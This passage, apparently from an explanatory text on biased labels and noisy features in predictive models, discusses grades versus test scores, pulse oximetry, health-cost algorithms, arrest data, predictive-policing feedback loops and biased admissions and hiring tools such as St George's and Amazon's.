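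One reason for the disagreement is the outcome being predicted. Graduating takes years of attending class and handing in work, and high-school grades depend on the same habits. Friedman and colleagues note that high-school GPA partly captures attendance, whereas a test score only describes students who were present on test day. Third Way's *What Matters Most for College Completion* reports that, among students with similar test scores, those with higher grades are much more likely to graduate, while test scores add little to the prediction among students with similar grades. Ivy-Plus colleges have less use for a predictor of graduation because nearly all of their students graduate.

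The outcome can't be the whole explanation, though. City Journal's *Which Colleges Need Standardized Tests the Most?* (2026), whose writer favours testing, reports that high-school GPA also predicted college GPA better than test scores did in the public system. An increase of one standard deviation in high-school GPA was associated with 0.36 more points of college GPA, compared with 0.14 for test scores. Friedman also told The College Fix that test scores still predict grades in later years at individual Ivy-Plus colleges, while high-school GPA still doesn't.

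Compressed grades explain more of the flat slope. Elaine Allensworth, whose research in Chicago found grades more predictive than ACT scores, told The Brown Daily Herald (*SAT, ACT scores more predictive of academic success at Ivy Plus schools*, 2024) that students at these colleges often have almost identical high-school GPAs. Luck makes up a larger share of the differences between compressed grades, as it does at Harvard, so it flattens the slope more. If grades were free of error, a narrow range wouldn't flatten the slope, because each extra point would still predict the same difference in outcome. Luck with a standard deviation of 0.1 cuts the slope by 6 percent if students' true averages have a standard deviation of 0.4, and by half if theirs is also 0.1. The ceiling at 4.0 adds to the problem by giving the same GPA to students who differ.

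Grading standards also vary between schools. When Friedman and colleagues compared students from the same high school, the slope on high-school GPA rose from 0.097 to 0.154, while the slope on test scores fell slightly. This is what the attenuation formula predicts if differences in school leniency had been acting as noise. Test scores were still much the stronger predictor. Within a high school, a 400-point difference in SAT scores predicted a difference of about 0.40 points in first-year GPA, while a 0.8-point difference in high-school GPA predicted a difference of about 0.12.

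The two populations were also selected differently. A student who gets into an Ivy-Plus college with weak grades usually has some other strength, which may also help in college and so make weak grades seem to matter less than they do. Friedman and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that it would not affect their comparison if these other strengths were related to grades and test scores in the same way. They may not be. For example, an admissions officer who forgives a B average from a notoriously strict school weakens the link between high-school GPA and college GPA without doing the same to test scores.

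Neither result applies to every college. A university deciding which feature to use should look at its own students and the outcome it cares about, and should expect grades to be less useful the closer its applicants' averages are to 4.0.

### Do test scores under-predict for disadvantaged students?

If test scores understate a group's preparation, its members should do better in college than others with the same score. Friedman and colleagues looked for this pattern but did not find it. At an SAT score of 1400, students from less advantaged high schools had first-year GPAs 0.03 points lower than their peers, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. The shortfall was 0.07 points for students whose parents had not been to college and 0.11 points for students from underrepresented racial and ethnic groups.

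Random error in the test would produce a shortfall in this direction, but probably a much smaller one. If two groups' average scores were 100 points apart and the test's reliability was 0.9, random error would account for only about 0.01 grade points. Most of the larger gaps must come from something else, such as preparation that the test does not cover or harder circumstances at college. The check also assumes that college grades are equally accurate for everyone. If the same disadvantage lowers both a student's test score and their college grades, the two will agree and the check will find no bias.

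### Measuring teachers' leniency

To measure the leniency in a high-school grade, a researcher needs other evidence of what the student learned. In *Easy A's, Less Pay*, Denning, Nesbit and colleagues (2026) used standardized tests from Los Angeles (2004 to 2013) and Maryland (2013 to 2023). They predicted each student's grade in mathematics or English from that year's test score, earlier grades and test scores, absences, suspensions and a few other characteristics. When a teacher's students consistently got higher grades than predicted, the researchers counted the excess as grade inflation. They also measured how readily a teacher gave a D or better instead of an F.

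These leniency estimates are themselves noisy features. To limit the effect of the noise, Denning and colleagues estimated each teacher's leniency in a given year from the teacher's other years, and pulled uncertain estimates toward the average. Multiplying a noisy estimate by its reliability shrinks its spread just enough to undo the attenuation the noise causes. They then checked whether a one-point rise in estimated leniency went with a one-point rise in grades. The rise in grades was 3 to 11 percent smaller than that, so little attenuation was left.

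The unexplained excess in grades doesn't seem to come from good teaching that the tests miss, such as teaching students to work in groups. Such teaching should help students the following year, but they did slightly worse. Having mathematics and English teachers who were one standard deviation more lenient lowered the next year's test scores by about 0.02 standard deviations. It also lowered high-school graduation by 0.8 percentage points in Los Angeles and 0.1 in Maryland. Denning and colleagues estimate that one such teacher reduces the combined lifetime earnings of a year's students by $213,872 in present value. Leniency about passing, by contrast, didn't change later test scores and raised graduation by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points.

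Because lenient grading slightly reduces what students learn, the error in a GPA is not quite independent of preparation, although the attenuation formula assumes it is. This effect, 0.02 standard deviations, is too small to make the formula unreliable. The drift in grades over time is a bigger problem. In Los Angeles, the GPA of students with average test scores rose by 0.23 points between 2004 and 2013, so a model trained on the earlier students would over-predict for the later ones.

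*High School Grade Inflation and Academically Discrepant College Readiness Indicators* (Sanchez, 2026) reports a similar trend nationally. Between 2014 and 2024, average high-school GPA among students with usable records rose from 3.22 to 3.40, while their average ACT score fell from about 21.0 to 19.3 out of 36. Sanchez works for ACT, which benefits if colleges distrust grades. The number of ACT takers also fell by about a third from its 2017 peak, so the students being compared may have changed. Still, the direction of the trend agrees with what Denning and colleagues found using state tests.

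The ACT report's most striking figure, that about 28 percent of students have grades far ahead of their test scores, is much weaker because it relies on statistical estimates of missing GPAs. The share with a recorded mismatch of this kind fell from 9.9 to 4.3 percent because a growing number of students did not report a GPA.

### Mathematics grades at UC San Diego

The University of California stopped considering SAT and ACT scores for students entering from 2021, which left its campuses more dependent on grades. At San Diego, the share of new students who had to start with school-level mathematics rose from 0.5 percent in 2020 to 6.0 percent in 2022 and 11.8 percent in 2025, according to the UCSD Department of Mathematics' *Math Placement Data and Early Math Courses*. The department changed its placement criteria in 2024, so the 11.8 percent figure is not directly comparable with the earlier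 ones. The share placed in any course below calculus rose from 13.9 percent in 2020 to a peak of 28.3 percent in 2022, then fell to 16.5 percent by 2025.

UC San Diego's *Senate-Administration Workgroup on Admissions Final Report* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.25 between students' average high-school mathematics grade and their mathematics placement. In 2024, more than a quarter of the students in the most basic course had a perfect 4.0 average in high-school mathematics. However, these figures cover only admitted students, and the campus's admissions scores closely track applicants' GPA rank within their high school. Grades would probably predict placement better among all applicants, whose grades vary more.

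The workgroup also tested whether grading standards were equal across the California high schools that sent students to the campus's mathematics-heavy majors, and rejected that hypothesis (p < 0.0001). It therefore proposed a "Math Index" that predicts an applicant's chance of needing remedial mathematics, using the applicant's high school as a feature alongside grades and courses.

Including the school as a feature lets the model correct for lenient grading, but the correction applies to everyone at the school. A student who mastered algebra at a lenient school gets the same deduction as a classmate who did not. Students from schools with many poor pupils, English learners or foster children would probably be affected most, since one in three students from these schools who enrolled in 2025 needed remedial mathematics. Some of the deduction would reflect poor teaching or a lack of advanced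 courses rather than lenient grading.

It's hard to tell how much of the decline in preparation came from dropping the tests. The pandemic disrupted schools in the same years, and UC San Diego doubled its enrolment from under-resourced schools between 2021 and 2022. *The UC got rid of the SAT in admissions* (Zinshteyn, 2026) reports that first-year GPAs across the University of California have risen since 2021 and that more students return for a second year. The rising GPAs are weak evidence of better preparation because college grading may also have become more lenient. About 3,000 current and former professors have asked for the tests back, and the university plans to finish a review by June 2027.

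### Pulse oximeters and skin tone

Physical instruments can also measure groups differently. A pulse oximeter clips onto a finger and estimates blood oxygen from the light that passes through the tissue. Skin pigment absorbs some of that light, and the devices tend to read too high for people with dark skin.

*Racial Bias in Pulse Oximetry Measurement* (Sjoding et al., 2020) compared oximeter readings with oxygen levels measured directly in arterial blood. It counted how often the arterial level was below 88 percent when the oximeter read 92 to 96 percent, a range that would reassure many doctors. At the University of Michigan's hospital, this happened in 88 of 749 measurements from Black patients (11.7 percent) and 99 of 2,778 from White patients (3.6 percent). In a second dataset from many hospitals, the figures were 17.0 and 6.2 percent.

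If a hospital trained a model on the Michigan measurements to predict dangerously low oxygen, using only whether a reading was between 92 and 96, the model would give every patient in that range the pooled risk of 5.3 percent (187 of 3,527). That is less than half the true rate for Black patients and well above the rate for White patients. Adding race to the model would correct both averages, but race is a crude stand-in for skin tone. A light-skinned and a dark-skinned Black patient would get the same correction, though the device may misread only one of them.

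A more accurate oximeter would help both patients. The US Food and Drug Administration's 2013 guidance suggested that manufacturers test a device on at least 10 people, including at least two with dark skin. In January 2025 the agency published draft guidance recommending at least 150 participants and a check that accuracy holds across skin tones. Draft guidance does not bind manufacturers, and better tests of new devices will not fix the oximeters hospitals already own.

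### Incomplete family histories and race terms

A record can also be wrong because it is incomplete. Doctors use a family history of cancer to decide whom to screen, but patients can report only what they know, and relatives who had little access to doctors may never have been diagnosed. In an invented example, 20 percent of people in each of two groups have a family history of some disease. Those with a family history have a 10 percent risk of the disease, and everyone else has a 2 percent risk. Clinics record 90 percent of the family histories in the first group and 40 percent in the second.

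| | First group | Second group |
|---|---|---|
| Average true risk | 3.6% | 3.6% |
| True risk with no recorded history | 2.2% | 3.0% |
| Group-blind prediction with no recorded history | 2.6% | 2.6% |
| Average group-blind prediction | 4.0% | 3.2% |

"No recorded history" is weaker evidence of low risk in the second group, because it includes more people whose relatives did have the disease. A model without group membership as an input will under-predict risk for the second group, although both groups have the same true risk. A model that can learn a separate rate for each group will predict the average risk correctly for both.

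In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied colorectal cancer among 77,836 adults in the Southern Community Cohort Study, a long-running study in the American South. Reported family history predicted cancer better for White participants than for Black participants. A model without race underpredicted Black participants' risk. Adding race improved the ranking of Black participants by risk and put more of them in the high-risk group, which could give them better access to screening.

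The evidence that race helped here is stronger than the evidence that it helped by correcting poor data. Black Americans have higher rates of colorectal cancer than White Americans for reasons that may include diet, poverty and access to screening, and a race term would pick up those differences even if every family history were complete. The argument also depends on cancer diagnoses being equally complete for both groups, because a biased label can make a helpful feature harmful.

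Critics of using race in clinical models can cite a widely used 2009 equation that raised the estimated kidney function of Black patients by about 16 percent. This made their disease look milder and could delay referral for a transplant. In 2021, US kidney specialists recommended a replacement that does not use race. A correction for missing family histories would also overstate risk for the group whose histories were missing more often if clinics began to record them better.

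Even a correct race term cannot recover missing family history. In the example, everyone in the second group without a recorded history gets a predicted risk of 3 percent, whether their true risk is 2 percent or 10 percent. If a clinic screens everyone above 2.8 percent, the term will get the high-risk patients screened, along with many others who have no family history. If the clinic screens only above 5 percent, the high-risk patients without a recorded history will be missed even with the term, and the clinic would have to find out about their relatives to identify them.

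## Spending, arrests and diagnoses as labels

Hospitals, insurers and police forces record their own actions, such as a diagnosis, a payment or an arrest, and developers use these records as labels for disease, need and crime. A case is recorded only if someone notices it and acts, so many labels miss cases, just as a family history leaves out any illness that no doctor diagnosed.

If nobody gets the label by mistake, the chance of a record is a product:

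P(Y = 1 | X) = P(Y* = 1 | X) × P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, X)

Here P(Y* = 1 | X) is the share of people with features X who have the condition, and P(Y = 1 | Y* = 1, X) is the detection rate, the share of those cases that the institution records. A model trained on the records can estimate only the product of the two. A recorded rate of 6 percent could mean that 10 percent of people are ill and doctors find 60 percent of cases, or that 7.5 percent are ill and doctors find 80 percent. As with the clerk's random errors, a detection rate that is the same for everyone preserves the ranking of people by risk, but the ranking can change if the rate varies with the features.

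Spending works the same way, with amounts in place of probabilities. A patient's bill depends on how ill they are, how much care they get for that illness and what the care costs.

### Health-care costs as a label for need

Many American health systems run care-management programs, which give extra help to patients with complex needs. Places are limited, so hospitals use algorithms to find candidates. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used records from a large teaching hospital to study a widely used commercial algorithm. Patients at or above the 97th percentile of the algorithm's risk score qualified automatically, and the system prompted doctors to consider enrolling those above the 55th.

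The algorithm's features came from the previous year's insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs, but not race. Its label was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Outside researchers rarely see the inputs, outputs and label of a commercial product, but in this study they had all three, so they could compare the scores with both costs and health.

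| Patients with the same risk score | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| Cost in the following year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost in the following year, top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Active chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

The score was well calibrated for cost. Black patients had slightly higher costs than White patients with the same score, so an auditor who checked the predictions against the label would have found no bias against Black patients. But they were considerably sicker, as measured by their number of chronic conditions. That count relies on diagnoses, which may be incomplete, but physical measurements also showed worse health. At the same score, Black patients' blood pressure was 5.7 mmHg higher, and their HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood sugar, was 0.6 percentage points higher. Earlier research associates these differences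 with 7.6 and 30 percent higher mortality, respectively.

Both results can be true because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If each condition added $3,000 to a White patient's annual bill and $2,400 to a Black patient's, an accurate prediction of $12,000 would give the same score to a White patient with four conditions and a Black patient with five. Adding race as a feature would have changed little, since people with the same score already had similar costs whatever their race.

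Everyone in the study had insurance, so lack of coverage cannot explain the difference in spending. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several other causes, including transport, work and child care, doctors' perceptions of Black patients, and Black patients' distrust of the health system. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor. Black patients in the study also had lower costs than White patients for surgery and specialists but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis, which may mean that some of them got treatment late.

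To estimate how many places Black patients lost as a result, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off. They swapped a White patient just above the cut-off with a Black patient just below it if the Black patient had more chronic conditions, and repeated this until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, the Black share of qualifying patients rose from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

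That figure is more a measure of the disparity than a forecast of what a better algorithm would do, because the swaps used patients' actual conditions, which no algorithm can predict perfectly. In a more realistic second experiment, the researchers trained three models on the same features, again without race, and changed only the label. The first model predicted total cost, the second avoidable cost (from emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up in the year. The table describes the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

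| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Training the model to predict chronic conditions instead of total cost nearly doubled the Black share of the group, to 26.7 percent. The patients selected would have accounted for a smaller part of the hospital's total spending but almost the same part of its avoidable spending. Chronic conditions are still an imperfect label because a doctor has to diagnose them. If doctors miss more of them in Black patients, the 26.7 percent share is too low.

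The doctors who made the final decisions corrected very little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2 percent of those who enrolled, and picking patients at random at each score level, at the same rates as the doctors, would have produced 18.3 percent. Picking the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions would have produced 29.2 percent.

### The developer's response and the industry since

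Obermeyer and colleagues took their results to the developer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million commercially insured patients across the country. It found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The two teams then kept the features and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 percent, to 7,758 conditions. This is strong evidence that the label caused most of the disparity, because little else changed. The change was experimental, and the researchers described adding it to the product as a goal for later development.

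In October 2019, New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth Group, whose subsidiary Optum sold the algorithm as Impact Pro. They told the company to show that the product did not discriminate or to stop using it, according to Government Technology's *NY Regulators Probe for Racial Bias in Health-Care Algorithm* (2019). The researchers who studied the algorithm offered other developers free help in removing bias, according to NIHCM, the foundation that funded the work.

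Researchers soon began to account for this problem. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* has developers check whether their prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) compared the same three labels using a method meant to detect distorted labels, and reports that the method could identify the least biased one from a sample of only 1,024 patients. Because the study started from the 2019 finding, it is better evidence for the method than for the finding.

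Parts of the health care industry still use models to predict cost. Managed Healthcare Executive (2025) describes a comparison of two models on more than 61,000 members of Medicaid, the US public insurance program for people with low incomes. The newer model identified 41 percent of the members who would be in the top 5 percent for spending, while the older one identified 29 percent. A model could improve in this way and still miss sick people who get little care, because they would not be among the high spenders.

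*Finding the Right Five Percent* (Bacaj, 2026) defends the practice. Bacaj, who runs a business at Conifer Health Solutions that sells care-management services, argues that projected cost can serve as "a practical proxy for clinical severity" because it correlates strongly with complexity, while methods of scoring and documenting illness vary widely between populations. The point about documentation is fair, since a clinic that codes every minor complaint will make its patients look sicker. But cost and illness were also highly correlated across all patients in the 2019 study, which still found a large gap between Black and White patients. These two examples do not establish how common cost labels are in 2026, but they show that respectable parts of the industry still openly treat cost as a measure of need.

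*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that the cost label would have passed a conventional evaluation of validity. That is true if the evaluation measures only how well the model predicts its label. But comparing the score with other measures of illness is also a conventional test of validity, and the 2019 team found the problem that way.

### Re-arrest as a label for re-offending

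American courts use risk assessment tools to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The label is usually a new arrest within a fixed period. For a crime to lead to an arrest, somebody has to report it or an officer has to see it, and then the police have to identify and arrest the offender. In 2019, victims reported about two in five violent crimes to the police. If police made an arrest in half of the reported cases, one crime in five would lead to an arrest. A person who committed one such crime would then have a 20 percent chance of getting the label, and a person who committed five would have a 67 percent chance if each arrest were independent of the others.

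Critics of these tools usually expect arrest data to exaggerate offending by Black people. Good evidence supports this for drug and traffic offences, which police mostly discover by actively looking for them. Some researchers therefore prefer to use arrests for violent crimes as labels, because officers have less discretion over them. They point out that the racial makeup of people arrested for violent crimes roughly matches victims' descriptions of offenders in surveys.

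Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* by calculating how often violent incidents led to an arrest. They used about 3.5 million incidents that police in 16 states reported to the FBI between 2007 and 2016. Each incident had one offender and one victim, both recorded as Black or White.

| Offence | Arrest rate, White offenders | Arrest rate, Black offenders |
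|---|---|---|
| Murder | 73% | 67% |
| Rape | 27% | 25% |
| Robbery | 36% | 19% |
| Aggravated assault | 62% | 44% |
| Simple assault | 57% | 43% |

White offenders were more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, by a wide margin for robbery and assault. Much of the difference comes from where the crimes took place. In Memphis, police made an arrest in 26 percent of simple assaults, compared with 54 percent in and around Nashville. Police in each area arrested Black and White offenders at similar rates. But Memphis accounted for 51 percent of Tennessee's simple assaults by Black offenders and only 5 percent of those by White offenders, so the statewide arrest rate was 20 percentage points higher for White offenders. Detroit had a similar effect on Michigan's figures. Even within a single police agency, arrest rates were generally somewhat higher for White offenders.

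Fogliato and colleagues offer two explanations for the low arrest rates in places with many Black offenders, where most victims are also Black. Police may put less effort into less serious violence against Black victims, or residents who distrust the police may be less willing to help them. Their data cannot distinguish between the two. Record-keeping may also account for some of the variation, for instance if some agencies do not submit incidents that end without an arrest. The data also include wrongful arrests, count most Hispanic people as White, and omit every crime that the police never heard about.

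The researchers also tried to isolate the effect of race with a regression that adjusted for the victim, the weapon, the place and other circumstances. The estimated effect was small for assault, and its sign depended on which incidents they included. For example, being White tended to raise an offender's chance of arrest when the victim was White, but the association was weaker or reversed when the victim was Black. They concluded that the model was too crude to support any causal claim. They also cited a study in which Black offenders were slightly more likely to be arrested than the White people they committed crimes with. Because the crime and place are the same for both offenders, this comparison is better evidence of how police treat two people in the same situation.

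A risk assessment tool, however, learns from the arrest rate whatever its cause. If one tool covers all of Tennessee, an assault in Memphis is half as likely to be labelled as the same assault in Nashville. The tool will tend to underestimate re-offending among people whose features are common in Memphis, most of whom are Black. This error favours Black defendants in court but harms potential victims, who are mostly Black too. The low arrest rate for rape likewise makes sex offenders look safer than people who commit aggravated assault. Fogliato and colleagues suggest designing tools that account for these differences or that predict only one type of crime.

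*The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) reaches the more familiar conclusion that arrest data are a flawed measure of recidivism because they are biased against Black people. It estimates the bias in data from COMPAS, a commercial risk assessment tool, and finds it similar in size to earlier estimates of bias in arrests. It also cites a gap of about 11 percent between Black and White people in rates of pretrial detention. The paper acknowledges that similar numbers do not prove a common cause, and the match is fairly weak evidence. Still, its conclusion about re-arrest in general is compatible with Fogliato's findings about violence. A label that counts any new arrest includes both drug possession, where heavy policing inflates the record, and assault, where a lack of arrests deflates it. The direction of the overall bias therefore depends on the mix of crimes and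 on the local police.

Returning to jail without a new crime further complicates the use of rearrest as a label. *Fairness Is More Than Algorithms* (2025) follows people with COMPAS scores until they are arrested again, return to custody for a non-criminal violation, or reach the end of the study. Someone who goes back to jail after two months for missing an appointment has little chance to be arrested for a crime in the following months. A yes-or-no label would record "no new arrest" both for that person and for someone who spent two years out of jail without being arrested.

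### How monitoring feeds back into the data

Arrest records also influence where police go next, and so which crimes they find. Suppose a city sends 100 patrols a month to two districts. A patrol finds an average of 3.69 drug incidents in district A and 2.82 in district B, so A has 57 percent of the crime. The city divides the patrols equally in the first month, and after that in proportion to the incidents recorded the month before.

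| Month | Patrols in A | Patrols in B | Incidents recorded in A | Incidents recorded in B | A's share of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 185 | 141 | 57% |
| 2 | 57 | 43 | 209 | 122 | 63% |
| 3 | 63 | 37 | 233 | 104 | 69% |
| 4 | 69 | 31 | 255 | 87 | 75% |
| 5 | 75 | 25 | 275 | 72 | 79% |
| 10 | 92 | 8 | 339 | 23 | 94% |

The first month's records are correct because the patrols were equal. From then on, the ratio of recorded crime between the districts is the ratio of actual crime multiplied by the ratio of patrols, and the city mistakes recorded crime for actual crime. In the tenth month, B still has 43 percent of the crime but only 6 percent of the records. If the districts had equal crime rates and the city had started with 60 patrols in A, A would keep 60 percent of the records indefinitely, and the data would seem to justify the original allocation.

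The two rates in this example are estimates of daily drug use in two Oakland neighbourhoods. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues used them in simulations in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017). In their own model, which has a longer memory, an officer chooses between two areas by drawing a coloured ball from an urn, and adds another ball of that area's colour after finding a crime there. They proved that if the officer finds crime on 10 percent of visits to one area and 11 percent of visits to the other, the officer will eventually spend essentially all their time in the second. If the rates are equal, the long-run split of their time is random and depends on the balls in the urn at the start. They also simulated PredPol, a commercial system that predicts where crime will occur, and found that its predictions varied widely between runs and did not settle on the correct rates.

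Crimes that residents report are less subject to this loop, because people can call the police from a district with no patrols. When reported and discovered crimes get equal weight, the urn model with the Oakland figures settles at about 60 percent of patrols for A, close to the correct 57 percent. But this result assumes that residents report crimes in proportion to how often they occur. If people in one district have given up calling the police, their reports will understate its crime no matter how many patrols it gets.

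The city can undo the distortion if it knows where its patrols went. Dividing each district's incidents by its number of patrols gives 3.69 and 2.82 again in every month. Ensign and colleagues propose a version that doesn't require changing the prediction software. If police visit one area 90 percent of the time, the city discards 90 percent of the incidents they discover there and 10 percent of those they discover in the other. In simulations, this brought both the urn model and PredPol close to the correct rates. The method works when the detection rate depends only on patrols, but it would not correct for officers who search people more readily in one district than in the other.

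Health care can have a similar loop. A patient enrolled in a care-management program sees more doctors, who may find more conditions and order more treatment. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) notes that enrolling a patient can raise their costs while improving their health. A model retrained on those costs would rate the patient as needier even as their need fell.

### Diagnosis as a label for disease

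Doctors can diagnose many diseases only in people who come to see them, and they do not test everyone who comes. *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026) adds that judgment and limited resources also affect which diagnoses clinicians record.

A model trained on diagnoses learns partly who gets tested. For example, people who see a doctor regularly might be healthier than those who rarely do, but have a much larger share of their illnesses diagnosed.

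| | See a doctor regularly | Rarely see a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| True rate of disease | 8% | 12% |
| Share of cases that doctors diagnose | 90% | 40% |
| Recorded rate | 7.2% | 4.8% |
| Undiagnosed disease among people without the label | 0.9% | 7.6% |

The model ranks the groups in the wrong order. Any feature that identifies regular patients, such as a past cancer screening, will look like a risk factor, even if those patients are healthier because they see a doctor. If a clinic then uses the model to decide whom to test, it will test the regular patients first and find more of their remaining cases, while the others stay undiagnosed.

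*A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* describes a stroke model whose statistically significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury. None of these has much to do with strokes, but they all appear in the records of people who use a lot of health care. The model therefore seems to be partly predicting health care use, and it may work well for those people and badly for everyone else.

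The cases that doctors miss are also unlikely to be a random sample. *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes* (Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard, 2024) studies diabetes and assumes that people without health insurance need more severe symptoms before they get a diagnosis. If so, the label means diabetes for insured people but something closer to advanced diabetes for the uninsured. A model trained on it will be worst at recognising early disease in uninsured patients, who would benefit greatly from an early test. The paper corrects for this with a statistical model of the diagnosis process, which requires outside estimates of how many cases go undiagnosed.

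### When the record is the intended outcome

UnitedHealth defended its algorithm by saying that it was highly predictive of cost, "which is what it was designed to do". That was accurate, and for some purposes, such as budgeting, it would be a complete defence. An insurer setting next year's budget needs to predict what it will actually pay, even if it will pay less for some patients because they get less care than they need. Spending is then the intended outcome, so the label is unbiased.

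A prediction made for budgeting can easily end up guiding patient care. One insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* (2023) said it used algorithms in almost every part of its business, including care management and actuarial work. A cost label suits actuarial work but not nurses' decisions about which patients to call.

Avoidable cost is a better label than total cost even for a hospital that cares only about saving money, which Obermeyer and colleagues accept as a reasonable motive for a care-management program. These programs save money mainly by preventing medical crises, and they increase spending on things like primary care and help at home. A patient who takes a very expensive drug every month may therefore have a high total cost but offer no savings. The model trained on avoidable cost selected a group that was 21.0 percent Black,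 compared with 14.1 percent for the model trained on total cost. Predicting how much enrolment would save would be better still, but it is harder because nobody can observe the same patient both in and out of the program.

The same reasoning applies to arrests and diagnoses. A clinic ordering insulin needs to predict how many patients will have a diabetes diagnosis, and a county planning its jail needs to predict arrests. If police in Memphis began to make twice as many arrests for the same number of assaults, the county should plan for twice as many assault arrests, but a judge should not consider any defendant more dangerous than before.

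## Past human decisions as labels

Labels such as "was admitted", "was hired" and "was investigated" record only that someone made that decision, whereas an arrest or a diagnosis usually has some connection to a crime or an illness. Organisations train on past decisions because they have thousands of them, while the intended outcome, such as how good an applicant would be at the job, is hard to define and unknown for everyone they turned away.

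Suppose that selectors form an impression of each applicant and say yes to those above a cut-off:

D = 1 if Q + S + e > c

Here D is the decision, Q is the applicant's merit by the selectors' own criteria, S is any prejudice or preference that the selectors share, e is luck (a tired reader, a good mood) and c is the cut-off, which depends on how many places there are. A model trained on D estimates P(D = 1 | X), the chance that past selectors would have accepted someone with features X. Q, S, e and c all affect that chance. If a budget cut halves the number of places, c goes up and the selectors reject many applicants they would have accepted the year before, though those applicants are no worse.

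Coston (2026) notes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that evaluations of hiring algorithms often use earlier hiring decisions as the outcome to be predicted. High accuracy in such an evaluation means that the model closely imitates those decisions, so a model that reproduces the selectors' prejudice will usually score better than one that doesn't.

### St George's Hospital Medical School

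St George's, a London medical school, automated its first round of selection decades before machine learning became common. In the 1970s Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and an assessor, studied how he and his colleagues chose candidates for interview and wrote a program to do the same. He wanted to save time and make the decisions more consistent. *A Blot on the Profession*, a 1988 editorial in the British Medical Journal, reports that by 1979 the program's results correlated 90 to 95 percent with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 the program did all of the initial selection.

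The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, a non-European name could worsen an applicant's score by 15 points, and being a woman worsened it by three points on average. Joe Collier, a lecturer at the school, recalls in *A racist episode a necessary reminder* (2020) that in November 1986 he asked an administrator using the program to enter one applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. The score rose from 19 to 37, a difference that matches the two penalties added together. Higher scores were worse, and the administrator told him that the man would get an interview and the woman would not.

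Collier and his colleague Aggrey Burke reported the school to the Commission for Racial Equality, which found that as many as 60 of about 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview because of their race or sex. The school interviewed about a quarter of its applicants, so 60 missed interviews would equal roughly one for every eight it held. *Figure it out* (Younge, 1995) also gives a figure of 60, but for non-white applicants alone.

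It is unclear whether a computer calculated the weights or Franglen set them by hand. Coston describes the program as trained on earlier admissions decisions, and Franglen told colleagues that its rules came from past admissions data. The editorial says the program was written after a careful analysis of how staff made their choices, then modified until its choices matched theirs, which sounds more like a person adjusting rules. Either way, the panel's decisions were the target, and the program copied the panel's bias along with its criteria.

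A senior committee reviewed the program before the school adopted it and saw nothing wrong. The make-up of the student body did not reveal a problem either, because about 12 percent of St George's students had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School. Younge explains that many of these students got in through clearing, the process that fills empty places after exam results come out. Clearing accounted for 37 percent of non-white entrants, compared with 11 percent of white entrants. This is also some evidence that the selectors had underrated the non-white students.

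The commission published its report on 25 February 1988, and Hansard's *St George's Medical School* (1988) records that the school accepted the findings. It offered places to three people it had rejected. An accidental benefit of the program was that it made the discrimination easy to prove. Collier needed only to change two entries on a screen, whereas a panel of assessors would remember a form they had already read.

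### Amazon's résumé tool

Amazon's abandoned recruiting tool is probably the best-known case, but the public evidence about its label is thin. *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018) relied on five people familiar with the project. They said a team began building the tool in 2014 to give applicants one to five stars. The team made 500 models for different jobs and locations, and trained each to recognise about 50,000 terms from past candidates' résumés. By 2015 the company had realised the ratings for technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The tool marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain". It favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed".

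Amazon's engineers removed the effect of those terms but could not be sure that other terms would not have a similar effect. The company disbanded the team by the start of 2017, partly because of the bias and partly because the tool recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, almost at random. Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, though it did not dispute that they had looked at the tool's recommendations.

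The tool's penalty for the word "women's" shows that a résumé model can penalise women, but it is weak evidence about where the penalty came from. Dastin reported only that the models looked for patterns in résumés submitted over ten years, most of them from men, though most retellings say that the tool learned from biased hiring decisions. If the label was who got hired, the penalty may reflect recruiters' prejudice. But if the models measured how closely a new résumé resembled the old ones, the same penalty could arise even if recruiters had never treated a woman unfairly. Missing features could also explain it, according to *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (Isley, Gaebler and Goel, 2026).

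### GRADE at the University of Texas

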